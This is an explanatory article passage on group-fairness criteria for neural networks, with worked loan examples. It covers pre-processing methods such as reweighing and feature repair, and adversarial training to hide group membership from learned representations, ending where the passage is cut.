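# Enforcing group fairness in neural networks before, during and after training, and the limits of each approach

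## What does it mean for a neural network to satisfy a group-fairness constraint?

Group fairness is a family of statistical requirements on models that make or inform decisions about people. Each requirement compares a rate, such as the share of loan applications that a bank approves, between groups and allows at most a small difference. The groups are defined by a recorded characteristic such as sex or race, called the group attribute. Researchers have studied group fairness mostly in lending, hiring, medicine and criminal justice, where models learn from past records and can carry the disparities in those records into new decisions. Individual fairness instead requires that similar people get similar predictions, whatever their group. In *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026) review methods that attempt both and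 note that the two often conflict.

Deleting the group attribute from the data does little to prevent unequal treatment. Other features often predict the attribute, so a model can treat groups differently without receiving it, as Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) point out in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. The remaining option is to constrain the model's outputs.

### From a score to a decision

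A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters. It passes a person's recorded features through a series of layers, each of which multiplies its input by a matrix and applies a simple nonlinear function. In the networks discussed here, the last layer produces one number per person, called the score. In a lending network, a higher score means that the applicant is more likely to repay. The raw score is often a logit, which can be any real number $z$. The formula $1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts it to a probability, so a logit of 0 becomes a probability of one half. The lender then makes a yes-or-no decision on each applicant by picking a threshold and approving everyone whose score reaches it.

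Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, write the training problem in its usual form. Given $N$ past applicants with features $x_i$ and true labels $y_i$ (repaid or not), find the parameters $\theta$ that minimise the average loss

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big),$$

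usually with a further term that discourages extreme parameter values. The loss $\ell$ is large when the score $f_\theta(x_i)$ points away from the label. Gradient descent works out how the average loss changes with each parameter and takes a small step in the direction that lowers it, over and over. Doing this on every record at every step is expensive, so in practice each step uses a mini-batch, a random handful of records whose average loss estimates the full one.

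Group membership does not appear in this loss. The loss also depends on scores, whereas applicants receive decisions, and much of the trouble in later methods comes from this difference.

### Three criteria and one set of loans

Write $D=1$ for an approval, $Y=1$ for an applicant who would repay, and $G$ for the group. Demographic parity means equal approval rates, up to a tolerance $\varepsilon$:

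$$\big|P(D=1\mid G=A)-P(D=1\mid G=B)\big|\le\varepsilon.$$

The left-hand side is the group gap. As a hard constraint, the inequality rules out any network whose gap exceeds $\varepsilon$, however accurate it is.

Hardt and colleagues proposed two criteria that also use the true label. Equal opportunity compares approval rates only among people who would repay, that is, the true positive rates:

$$\big|P(D=1\mid Y=1,G=A)-P(D=1\mid Y=1,G=B)\big|\le\varepsilon.$$

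Equalized odds adds the same condition for $Y=0$, so the false positive rates (approval rates among people who would default) must match too. The larger of the two gaps must be within the tolerance. Summaries of equalized odds vary, however. Benítez-Peña and colleagues average the two signed differences, so a gap in favour of group A among repayers could cancel a gap in favour of group B among defaulters.

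Suppose 800 applicants belong to group A and 200 to group B. In group A, 500 would repay; the lender approves 350 of them and 50 of the other 300. In group B, 100 would repay; the lender approves 50 of them and 10 of the other 100. (A real lender would not know what the refused applicants would have done.)

| Quantity | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate: share who would repay | 500/800 = 62.5% | 100/200 = 50% | 12.5 points |
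| Approval rate | 400/800 = 50% | 60/200 = 30% | 20 points |
| True positive rate | 350/500 = 70% | 50/100 = 50% | 20 points |
| False positive rate | 50/300 = 16.7% | 10/100 = 10% | 6.7 points |
| Predictive value: share of approved who repay | 350/400 = 87.5% | 50/60 = 83.3% | 4.2 points |

With a tolerance of 5 points, the lender fails all three criteria. The demographic parity and equal opportunity gaps are both 20 points, and the lender fails equalized odds on both true positive and false positive rates.

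A lender can satisfy demographic parity without satisfying equalized odds. If the lender approves 40 more people in group B, all of whom will default, group B's approval rate rises to 100/200, or 50%, and demographic parity holds exactly. But the true positive rates do not change, and half of group B's would-be defaulters now hold loans they cannot repay. Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity because it permits careful selection in one group and careless selection in the other, which can happen without ill will when one group has little training data. They also object that it excludes the perfect predictor. A lender who approved exactly the people who would repay would approve 62.5% of group A and 50% of group B, which satisfies equalized odds but violates demographic parity by 12.5 percentage points.

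These objections apply only when the label is trustworthy. If past discrimination affected who was recorded as having "succeeded", equalized odds measures errors against that biased record. For some purposes, equal proportions are also the goal. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers demographic parity well suited to employment and admissions, where law or policy may call for equal rates, but hard to justify for predicting reoffending.

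### Equal average scores do not give equal decisions

All three criteria concern decisions, but many methods for neural networks constrain the groups' average scores instead, because an average score, unlike a count of approvals, changes smoothly with the network's parameters. For example, Troxell, Roemer and Montúfar (2026) constrain average logits in the classification experiments of *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning*, and describe such constraints as tractable proxies for the classical criteria.

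Two groups can satisfy this proxy constraint and still have very different approval rates. Suppose each group has four applicants, with logits (1, 1, 1, −3) in group A and (−1, −1, −1, 3) in group B. Both groups average 0, so a constraint on average logits holds with zero tolerance. But at a threshold of 0, the lender approves 75% of group A and 25% of group B. The average probabilities from the formula above also differ, at about 0.56 for group A and 0.44 for group B.

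An identity shows where the 50 points went. For a score $S$ with finite averages,

$$E[S\mid A]-E[S\mid B]=\int\big(P(S\ge t\mid A)-P(S\ge t\mid B)\big)\,dt.$$

So the gap in average scores is the sum of the signed decision gaps over every threshold $t$. In the example, group A's approval rate is 25 percentage points lower than the other group's for thresholds between −3 and −1, 50 points higher between −1 and 1, and 25 points lower between 1 and 3. Each range has length 2, so the contributions are −0.5, +1 and −0.5, which sum to zero. But the lender uses only one threshold, so its approval rates can still differ between the groups.

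Han, Jiang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Retiring ΔDP* that the usual measures of demographic parity can miss differences between groups. In one of their toy examples, four members of group 0 have a predicted probability of 0.4 and the fifth has 0.9, while all six members of group 1 have 0.5. Both groups average 0.5, but at a threshold of 0.5, one person in five passes in group 0 and everyone passes in group 1. They also trained a network on US census data with a penalty on the gap in average probabilities. The averages for men and women were almost the same, but the two distributions of scores still had visibly different shapes.

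Measuring decisions directly solves only part of this, because the gap depends on the threshold. Another of their examples has scores of 0.35 and 0.55 in one group and 0.45 and 0.65 in the other. At a threshold of 0.5, half of each group is approved. At 0.6, none of the first group and half of the second are approved. (The paper prints a gap of 0.67 here, but the four numbers give 0.5.) Thresholds change in practice, for instance when a college has more places one year than the next. Han and colleagues therefore propose measuring the area between the two groups' cumulative score curves, which amounts to taking the absolute value of the difference inside the integral above. For the logit example that area is 2, where the difference in averages was 0. The area is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and then demographic parity holds at every common threshold. Similarly, Hardt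 and colleagues note that if the score is independent of the group among people with the same label, any threshold on it satisfies equalized odds.

That is a much stronger demand than most applications need, and harder to meet. Troxell and colleagues observe that equal averages can be exactly what the user wants when the output is itself the quantity of interest, such as a predicted wage. But it is a mistake to report equal average logits as equal treatment in yes-or-no decisions.

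Kliachkin and colleagues constrain yet another quantity, the gap between each group's average loss and the mean over groups. Two groups can have equal average loss even when one group's errors are mostly wrongful refusals and the other's are mostly wrongful approvals, so this constraint too needs a separate check on decisions.

### Satisfied for which people?

A claim that a constraint "holds" must also specify which set of people it holds for. The weakest useful claim is that it holds on the training sample, which anyone with the records can verify by counting, as in the loan table.

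A constraint that holds on every batch may not hold on the whole sample, and vice versa. Suppose one batch has 90 people from group A and 10 from group B, and the lender approves 80% of each group. A second batch has 10 from group A and 90 from group B, and the lender approves 20% of each. Both batches have a gap of zero, but when they are pooled, the lender has approved 74 of 100 people in group A and 26 of 100 in group B. Troxell and colleagues prove that, for averages and rates, the pooled gap can exceed the per-batch tolerance by at most an amount proportional to how far any batch's group mix strays from the overall mix. If every batch has the same mix, the pooled gap stays within the tolerance.

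Fairness gaps are also hard to measure on small batches. A random batch of 20 from the loan applicants contains four members of group B on average, and an approval rate among four people can only change in steps of 25 percentage points. About one in eight of these batches contains no member of group B who repays, so its equal opportunity gap is undefined.

Regulators and applicants presumably care whether the constraint holds for people outside the data. A guarantee for those people has to be probabilistic, for example that with probability at least 95% over the random draw of the training sample, the gap is at most $\varepsilon$ in the population the sample came from. Measuring the gap in the sample does not establish this, because sample rates differ from population rates by chance. Hardt and colleagues ignore this sampling error and treat the joint distribution of group, label and prediction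 as known. A guarantee about the original population also stops applying when the population changes, for instance when the lender opens in another region, unless we add assumptions about how it changes.

A network that "satisfies the constraint" might have average logits that match across groups on each training batch, or decision rates that differ between groups by at most 5 percentage points in next year's population. The second claim is far stronger, and published results do not always make clear which kind they support.

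### Where the methods act

There are three places to intervene, and the field sorts its methods accordingly.

- Pre-processing changes the training data. The lender might give the records of group B's repayers more weight, then train as usual.
- In-processing changes the training. The lender might add a term to the loss that grows with the group gap, or minimise the loss subject to a constraint.
- Post-processing leaves the trained network alone and changes what happens to its outputs. The lender might use a lower threshold for group B.

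Benítez-Peña and colleagues cite an earlier review that counted 123 publications using pre-processing, 212 using in-processing and 56 using post-processing, with some overlap. Where a method intervenes limits what it can guarantee. Pre-processing changes only the data, so it doesn't directly control the final decisions. Post-processing does, but it works with scores from a network trained without the constraint. The fairness layer of Troxell and colleagues is a final network layer that replaces a batch of outputs with the closest batch meeting the constraint. It acts during both training and use, so it doesn't fit neatly into one of these categories.

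### Why the criteria conflict, and how much it matters

No choice among the three families removes the need to choose a criterion, because when base rates differ the criteria pull against each other.

Demographic parity and equalized odds conflict by simple arithmetic. A group's approval rate is the true positive rate times its base rate, plus the false positive rate times the remainder. If both groups share the same true and false positive rates, their approval rates therefore differ by

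$$(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})\times(\text{difference in base rates}).$$

If both loan groups had group A's error rates, their approval rates would still differ by (0.70 − 0.167) × 0.125, or 6.7 percentage points. Here 0.70 and 0.167 are the approval rates for repayers and defaulters, and 0.125 is the difference between the two groups' repayment rates. The gap disappears only if the groups repay at the same rate or the lender approves repayers and defaulters at the same rate, which would make the network useless for telling them apart.

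The better-known conflict involves predictive value. It came out of a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants for their risk of reoffending. (The "positive" label is the bad outcome in that setting.) Journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. The vendor, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating meant the same chance of reoffending in both groups. Chouldechova showed that both could be right. With base rate $p$, predictive value PPV, false positive rate FPR and false negative rate FNR (one minus the true positive rate), every classifier obeys

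$$\text{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR}).$$

The false positive rates in the loan table match this formula, which gives 1.667 × 0.143 × 0.70 = 0.167 for group A and 1 × 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.10 for group B. If both groups had the same PPV and FNR, the ratio of their false positive rates would have to equal the ratio of their $p/(1-p)$ values, which is 5 to 3 for the loans. In Chouldechova's COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so equal PPV and FNR would require a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

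Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores without a threshold. Their conditions are calibration within each group (of the people with score 0.7, 70% are positives), equal average scores among the positives of the two groups, and equal average scores among the negatives. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. To see why, suppose negatives have average score $x$ and positives have average score $y$ in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate $p$, so $(1-p)x+py=p$, or $(1-p)x=p(1-y)$. Two different values of $p$ can satisfy this only if $x=0$ and $y=1$, which is perfect prediction.

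These theorems concern exact equality, which hardly anyone needs. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2022) allowed false positive rates, false negative rates and predictive values to each differ between groups by up to 5 points. They found many feasible combinations when base rates differed by up to 10 points, and sometimes up to 20. Kleinberg and colleagues had also proved an approximate version of their theorem, in which fairness conditions can nearly hold only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. But that version does not establish how close to equal or perfect these must be at a margin of 5 points, so the results do not contradict each other.

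The loan example fits the optimistic reading. If the lender leaves group B as it is and withdraws approval from 100 of the repayers and 14 of the others it now approves in group A, as a lottery among the approved would do on average, group A has a true positive rate of 50%, a false positive rate of 12% and a predictive value of 87.4%. The gaps to group B are 0, 2 and about 4 points, so all three are within the margin even though the base rates are 12.5 points apart. The fix is unattractive because nobody in group B gains and 114 people in group A lose their loans. It also leaves a gap of 5.75 points in approval rates, which demographic parity compares, but Bell and colleagues did not include demographic parity among the criteria they tested together.

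They also tested 32 combinations of a prediction task and a group attribute from five real datasets. For each, they used a solver to look for a way to select a given share of the people while keeping all three gaps within the margin. Only three combinations had no solution at any share. One was a Ukrainian school examination in German, where the base rates were 27% for rural and 8.6% for urban students. When base rates were near one half, solutions could exist despite a large difference between groups. A census task on travel time, with a spread of about 21 points between racial groups, had solutions for shares from 5% to 55%.

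However, the solver had access to the true labels when it chose. A selection shown to exist this way corresponds to some function from people to decisions, but that function may only look up each person in a list, and a network that has to work from features may be unable to reproduce it. Bell and colleagues leave open how to find a usable model in the feasible set.

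## Does changing the training data make a neural network fair?

Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, developed several pre-processing methods for data in which the label depends on the group. The loan data is an example, since 62.5% of group A and 50% of group B repay. The methods aim to produce a training set in which label and group are independent.

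### Reweighing, relabelling and resampling

Reweighing gives each record a weight, and training multiplies the record's loss by it. The weight is the share that a combination of group and label would have if the two were independent, divided by the share it actually has:

$$w(g,y)=\frac{P(G=g)\,P(Y=y)}{P(G=g,\;Y=y)}.$$

Group A makes up 80% of the 1,000 loan applicants, and 60% of all applicants repay. If repayment were independent of group, A's repayers would make up 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of the data. They actually make up 50%, so each gets a weight of 0.48/0.50 = 0.96.

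| Group and label | Records | Share under independence | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, repays | 500 | 48% | 0.96 | 480 |
| A, defaults | 300 | 32% | 1.07 | 320 |
| B, repays | 100 | 12% | 1.20 | 120 |
| B, defaults | 100 | 8% | 0.80 | 80 |

After weighting, 60% of each group repays, and no label or feature has changed.

For learning algorithms that cannot use weights, Kamiran and Calders resample the data, drawing records with replacement until the four cells hold 480, 320, 120 and 80. In a variant called preferential sampling, a preliminary model ranks the records, and the method duplicates or drops those closest to the border between yes and no, where they think discrimination is most likely to have changed the outcome. They also propose "massaging", which changes labels. In the loan data, it would mark 20 of B's defaulters as repayers and 20 of A's repayers as defaulters.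 Changing labels is reasonable if they record past human decisions that may have been biased, such as who got hired, but hard to defend if they record whether somebody repaid.

Kamiran and Calders say only that a classifier trained on modified training data is "likely" to discriminate less. They report that massaging and preferential sampling reduced the gap in approval rates with little loss of accuracy, but their main experiments used naive Bayes, nearest-neighbour and decision-tree classifiers, not neural networks.

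The inference can fail, as the loan data show. Suppose the network's only input is whether an applicant's income is high or low. In group A, 400 of the repayers and 150 of the defaulters have high incomes. In group B, 60 of the repayers and 20 of the defaulters do. Without weights, 73% of high-income applicants repay and 38% of low-income ones do, so a network that approves likely repayers approves everyone with a high income and nobody else. With the weights, the figures are 72% and 39%, so the network approves the same applicants, who make up 69% of group A and 40% of group B. The gap remains because reweighing makes the label independent of the group, but income still depends on the group and the network's decisions are based on income.

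If a very large network fits every training label, its approval rates on the training data match the groups' base rates, however the training examples were weighted. The approval rates therefore differ by 12.5 points, as the base rates do.

Reweighing therefore guarantees a property of the weighted data but nothing about the decisions of a network trained on them. Troxell and colleagues accordingly class pre-processing among the methods that cannot ensure that a network strictly meets a chosen tolerance.

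### Repairing the features

If the features are the problem, the lender can use feature repair, which gives a feature the same distribution in every group. One way is to match ranks, so that applicants at the 30th percentile of income in group A and in group B get the same repaired income. This removes the income difference between the groups while preserving the order within each. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, also consider partial repair, which moves the data only part of the way and so keeps more of the original information.

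Repairing features one at a time is not enough, because a neural network can combine them to infer the group. For example, two yes-no features might each be true for half of each group, but always agree in group A and always differ in group B. Together they identify the group exactly, even though neither gives any information about it alone, and a small network can learn the combination.

Feldman and colleagues therefore test the features jointly, by training a classifier to predict the group from everything else. They measure its balanced error rate, the average of its error rates on the two groups, which is 50% for pure guessing. This connects directly to the group gap. Suppose somebody guesses "group A" for every approved applicant and "group B" for every refused one. With the lender's original decisions, the guess is wrong for 50% of group A and 30% of group B, so its balanced error rate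 is 40%. In general,

$$\text{balanced error rate}=\frac{1-\text{gap in approval rates}}{2}.$$

If no function of the features can predict the group with a balanced error rate below 47.5%, no network using only those features can have a demographic parity gap above 5 points. Feldman and colleagues state their version of this result in terms of the ratio of approval rates, using the 0.8 threshold from US disparate-impact law. The lender's ratio is 30/50, or 0.6. In their experiments, no dataset that passed the test produced a classifier with a ratio far below 0.8.

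This is an exception to the rule that pre-processing guarantees nothing about the network, but it is difficult to use. The guarantee holds only if no predictor can identify the group from the data, but the lender sees only that one predictor failed on one sample. A larger network might succeed. The condition also guarantees only demographic parity, and meeting it removes any information about repayment that also identifies the group. Methods that train a network to produce group-blind representations have the same goal and the same difficulty.

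### Why weights fade in large networks

Weighting some training records more heavily than others changes which mistakes a model makes if the model is too simple to classify every record correctly. Many neural networks have more parameters than training records and can fit them all, so they may make no training mistakes for the weighting to redistribute.

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) tested what weights do in that case. They trained a network to tell 5,000 photographs of cats from 5,000 of dogs, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256, for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data). Early in training, the class weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. By the end, they had no clear effect. On an average test image, 82% of the models with different class weights agreed on the label, compared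 with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting point. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first uses majority votes over nine runs, which removes some noise. Flipping 5% of the training labels made little difference, because the network could fit those too. The experiment weighted classes rather than groups, but the mechanism doesn't depend on what the weights represent.

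The mechanism comes from the shape of the usual loss. Let $m$ be the margin, meaning how far the score lies on the correct side of zero. For a well-fitted example the logistic loss is close to $e^{-m}$, and with weight $w$ it becomes

$$w\,e^{-m}=e^{-(m-\ln w)}.$$

A weight of 256 therefore has the same effect as subtracting 5.5 from the margin. Once every example is on the correct side, training can keep lowering the loss by scaling up all the scores. As it does, the margins grow without limit and the fixed 5.5 matters less and less. The weights of 1.20 and 0.80 for group B differ by only 0.4 on this scale.

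When a linear model is trained by gradient descent on separable data, its boundary approaches the maximum-margin boundary, the one farthest from the nearest examples on either side. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) explains formally why weighting the examples does not change this limit. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) gives a short argument for whole-number weights. A weight of 3 is the same as having three copies of the record, and copies do not move the maximum-margin boundary.

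Changing the weights during training does not solve the problem, as Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) showed in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*. (ERM, empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary unweighted training.) Their result covers group DRO, a popular method that keeps raising the weight of whichever group currently has the highest loss. The proof is easiest to see for a linear model with squared loss and more parameters than examples. Each gradient step adds a combination of the training inputs to the parameters, and the weights affect only the proportions. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one set of parameters reachable in this way fits every label, so every weighting that drives the training loss to zero produces the same model.

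Zhai and colleagues extended this result to very wide networks trained with squared loss. As the width grows, the weighted network's outputs on new inputs approach those of the unweighted network. This holds if the example weights converge to positive values, the learning rate is small and training continues indefinitely. Networks this wide behave almost like linear models, and the researchers acknowledge that the results may not apply to ordinary networks. For classification without regularisation, their proof covers only linear models.

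Despite these theorems, weights can still have an effect in practice. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, the effect often lasted well beyond the usual length of training. A language model that people normally fine-tune for three or four epochs needed more than 100 before its predictions settled. But the strength of the correction then depends on when the lender stops training, which the reweighing formula does not specify.

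### Ways to restore the effect

Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation, a penalty on the squared size of the parameters, restored some of the effect. This fits the explanation above, since the penalty stops the scores from growing without limit. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training but does not limit the scores, did not help. Byrd and Lipton object that the lender would now be setting the strength of the correction through an unrelated quantity. Zhai and colleagues add that, in their wide-network setting with squared loss, the penalty can work only if it makes the network fit its training data noticeably worse. If the regularised network's training loss falls below $\epsilon$, its outputs differ from those of the unweighted network by at most an amount of order $\sqrt{\epsilon}$.

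Wang, Chatterji and colleagues blame the loss function instead. They replace its exponential tail with a polynomial one, so that a well-fitted example with weight $w$ and margin $m$ has a loss of roughly $w/m^{\alpha}$. The weight then rescales the margin instead of shifting it, and its effect doesn't fade as margins grow. They proved this for linear models and tested it on networks trained past the point of fitting every example. One task was to tell cats from dogs, with ten times as many cats in the training data. The other was to classify hair colour in celebrity photographs, with group sizes from 1,446 down to 33. With weights, the new loss beat the usual one by up to 9 percentage points of accuracy on balanced test sets. However, the best weights differed from the standard ones. In their theoretical setting, the right weight is the cube of the imbalance, or about 1,000 for a ratio of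 10 to 1. A lender who adopts this loss therefore has to tune the weights and can't rely on the simple calculation that made reweighing attractive.

Discarding data is cruder but surprisingly effective. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared several methods on two image and two text datasets. It defined a group as a combination of label and attribute, such as blond men, and measured accuracy on the group where the model did worst. One of the methods, subsampling, discards examples until every group is the size of the smallest. The table gives averages over the four datasets.

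| Training method | Worst-group accuracy after tuning | Change with weak regularisation and no early stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 73.5% | −9.4 points |
| Group reweighting | 78.4% | −12.0 points |
| Group subsampling | 78.8% | −1.5 points |
| Group DRO | 80.5% | −10.3 points |

Without early stopping and strong regularisation, reweighting's advantage over unweighted training shrinks from 4.9 points to 2.3, while subsampling keeps nearly all of its accuracy. Removing a training record can move the decision boundary in a way that reducing its weight can't. Early stopping may work partly for the same reason, because when a weighted sampler draws equal numbers from each group, a short run uses all the records from the small groups but only some from the large ones.

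Subsampling discards most of the data. In the celebrity dataset, the smallest group has 1,387 of about 163,000 images, so cutting all four groups to that size keeps 3.4% of the images. The loan data would shrink from 1,000 records to 400. The lender also needs to know group membership to choose between trained models. When Idrissi and colleagues selected models by average accuracy instead, subsampling lost 10 points and reweighting lost 17.

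Zhai and colleagues are more pessimistic, citing large comparisons in which such methods rarely beat unweighted training on real applications, even with early stopping. The choice of datasets may explain some of the disagreement, since Idrissi and colleagues suspect that simple balancing works best where a misleading correlation runs through most of the data. They also measure the worst group's accuracy, which can improve while the gap between groups widens. This happens, for example, if the worst group's accuracy rises by 5 points and the best group's by 7.

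### New examples, and features nobody labelled

Zhai and colleagues' theory suggests that the training examples and the starting point matter more than how the examples are weighted, and they recommend collecting or generating more data. Synthetic augmentation generates data for groups with few records. Troxell and colleagues cite Ktena and colleagues (2024), who added realistic synthetic medical scans for underrepresented groups to reduce bias. They made the scans with diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. A new scan can move the model's decision boundary, unlike a copy or a weight. But the generator learns what a group's scans look like from data, and if it has seen few of them, it may reproduce their peculiarities.

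Adding or removing examples can balance a dataset only on attributes that someone has recorded. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, studied networks that recognise objects or activities in photographs of people. They trained a second network, the attacker, to guess a person's gender from the first network's outputs. They measured bias amplification as the difference between this attacker's success and that of an attacker given the true labels, with random errors added to the labels to match the first network's accuracy.

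For objects, the attacker guessed gender correctly 70.5% of the time from the model's outputs and 60.5% from the labels, an amplification of 9.9 points. Wang, Zhao and colleagues then subsampled the images so that each object appeared about equally often with men and with women. The attacker's accuracy fell to 63.2% from the outputs and 52.9% from the labels, but the amplification rose slightly, to 10.4 points. For activities, the amplification rose from 20.5 to 21.6 points.

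Troxell and colleagues cite this paper for the claim that pre-processing can amplify bias, but the results don't fully support that. The amplification existed before balancing and barely changed afterwards, while the attacker's accuracy at predicting gender from the network's outputs fell by 7 points for objects and 2 for activities. The measure may also overstate the problem, because the attacker saw the network's raw scores in one case and yes-or-no labels in the other, and scores carry more information. Balancing also left far fewer images, and the networks became less accurate. Even so, after balancing the attacker was still right 63% of the time for objects and 75% for activities, well above the 50% expected from guessing.

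Wang, Zhao and colleagues suggest that the networks rely on unlabelled features that are correlated with gender. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of men and women cooking, and children often appear in the cooking pictures. If nobody has labelled the children, the network may use them as evidence of cooking. If children also appear more often with women across the whole dataset, the network will predict cooking too often for women. Balancing men and women within the cooking label doesn't remove this correlation, and neither does adding synthetic pictures of men cooking if the generator leaves the children out.

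## Can a network be trained to ignore group membership?

Deleting the group attribute or balancing the dataset leaves other inputs that reveal the group. A network can learn group membership from these inputs even when its task is unrelated to it. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained a small network to classify tweets as positive or negative. Their data had equal numbers of tweets by Black and white authors for each sentiment (with race inferred from location and wording), and the network never received the author's race. They then trained a second network, the attacker, to guess race from the first network's representation, the list of numbers that a middle layer produces for each tweet. The attacker was right 64.5% of the time, versus 50% for random guessing.

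The later layers of a network receive only the representation that the earlier layers produce. If this representation carried no information about group membership, decisions based on it could not differ systematically between groups. Several methods therefore try to train such representations.

### Training against an adversary

In *Learning Fair Representations*, Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013) balanced encoding the data as well as possible against hiding group membership. Their method describes each person by their probabilities of belonging to various clusters, chosen so that a person's cluster reveals nothing about their group. In *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, Edwards and Storkey (2015) replaced the clusters with the more flexible output of a neural network and trained a second network to predict group membership from that output.

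In the lending example, an encoder turns an applicant's features into a representation. From this, a predictor estimates whether the applicant will repay, and an adversary estimates which group the applicant belongs to. (An optional decoder reconstructs the original features, which keeps the representation useful for other tasks.) Without the decoder, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\max_{\phi}\;\gamma E(\theta)+\beta D(\theta,\phi).$$

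Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the encoder and predictor, and $\phi$ for those of the adversary. $E$ is the predictor's average loss, $D$ is the average log-probability that the adversary assigns the correct group, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are fixed weights. Training adjusts $\phi$ to raise $D$ and adjusts $\theta$ to lower the whole sum. Without $E$, the encoder could give everyone the same representation.

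Suppose an applicant from group B repaid, and the representation is a single number, $r=1$. The adversary's probability for group B is $1/(1+e^{-ar})$ with $a=1$, or 0.73. With a step size of 0.5, the adversary's update raises $a$ to 1.13 and the probability to 0.76. The adversary then stays fixed while the encoder and predictor take their step. Lowering $r$ would reduce the adversary's probability for group B, but if the predictor uses the same formula with its own coefficient of 1, it would also reduce the predicted probability of repayment. With equal weights, the two gradients are 0.28 and 0.27 in opposite directions, so $r$ hardly moves. A larger $\beta$ would push $r$ down, which would hide the group better but make the prediction less accurate.

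Edwards and Storkey alternate these two steps from one mini-batch to the next. They give no guarantee that this converges. The encoder gets weak gradients if the adversary is too good and uninformative ones if it is too poor, so the two need to be kept in some balance. Elazar and Goldberg take both steps at once, using a layer that passes the representation to the adversary unchanged but reverses the sign of the gradient on its way back.

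Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, also train a predictor and an adversary together, but their adversary sees the predictor's output instead of the representation. Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, point out that an optimal adversary that sees only the output, with a suitable objective, measures the gap between groups, so the method is equivalent to adding that gap to the loss. They instead give the adversary the representation. The best possible adversary's score then bounds the demographic parity gap of every classifier trained on that representation, as in Feldman and colleagues' test for repaired features. For equalized odds, the adversary also receives the true label.

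The method counts as pre-processing or in-processing depending on who uses the result. Madras and colleagues imagine a data owner who releases the representation to vendors, who then train their own classifiers on it. In that case the method is pre-processing, because the vendors receive altered training data, and the owner needs a guarantee that covers classifiers nobody has trained yet. If a lender instead trains all the parts together and keeps the predictor, the method is in-processing, and the lender can directly measure the gap of the one predictor it will use.

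Madras and colleagues tested the first arrangement on insurance records, with age (over or under 70) as the group attribute. They trained classifiers for ten medical conditions on the released representation, without any fairness term. They measured the equalized odds gap by adding together the gaps in false positive and false negative rates between the two age groups. On average, this gap was about 20% smaller than for classifiers trained on the original data, but for one condition it was still 0.44.

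### Why beating one adversary proves little

The bound holds for the best possible adversary, but the one produced by training may be weaker. To test how much this matters, Elazar and Goldberg trained encoders against an adversary until its accuracy was close to 50%, which looks like complete success. They then froze each encoder and trained a new attacker with the same architecture on the same data.

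| Task and hidden attribute | Attacker, no adversarial training | Attacker, after adversarial training | Gap that the attacker itself would have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 12.0 points |
| Mentions another user, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 26.2 points |
| Mentions another user, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 17.0 points |
| Mentions another user, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 14.6 points |

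In the first case the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%, but the attacker reached 59.7% on new tweets. The last column uses the earlier formula linking the gap to the balanced error rate, which equals the attacker's error rate here because the groups are the same size. A vendor who wanted to discriminate could therefore get a gap of at least 26 points from the second representation. The predictor trained alongside the encoder may have a much smaller gap, so these numbers matter most when somebody releases the representation.

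Adversarial training probably fails because the adversary has to keep up with an encoder that changes at every step, while the attacker trains on a fixed one. Elazar and Goldberg checked whether the encoder had removed the attributes only from its training data, but attackers could recover them there too. Stronger adversaries helped only somewhat. For sentiment and race, larger adversaries were no better, and using five at once lowered the attacker's accuracy only from 56.0% to 54.8%. With ten, the network failed to learn its main task. No setting worked best in every case, and none removed the leak completely.

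Madras and colleagues ran a similar check on their insurance data. A separately trained network predicted the age group from their representation with 76.1% accuracy, compared with 78.7% from a representation trained without fairness measures. Always guessing the larger group would have been right about 74% of the time, so most of the detectable information about age was gone. But this test, like the adversary used in training, shows only what one network could find. *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022) acknowledges the same limit for its improved training procedure and suggests training against a series of increasingly strong adversaries.

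### What hiding the group costs in accuracy

If the encoder hid the group perfectly, every classifier using its output would satisfy demographic parity. Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that any classifier satisfying demographic parity must make a minimum number of errors when the groups' base rates differ.

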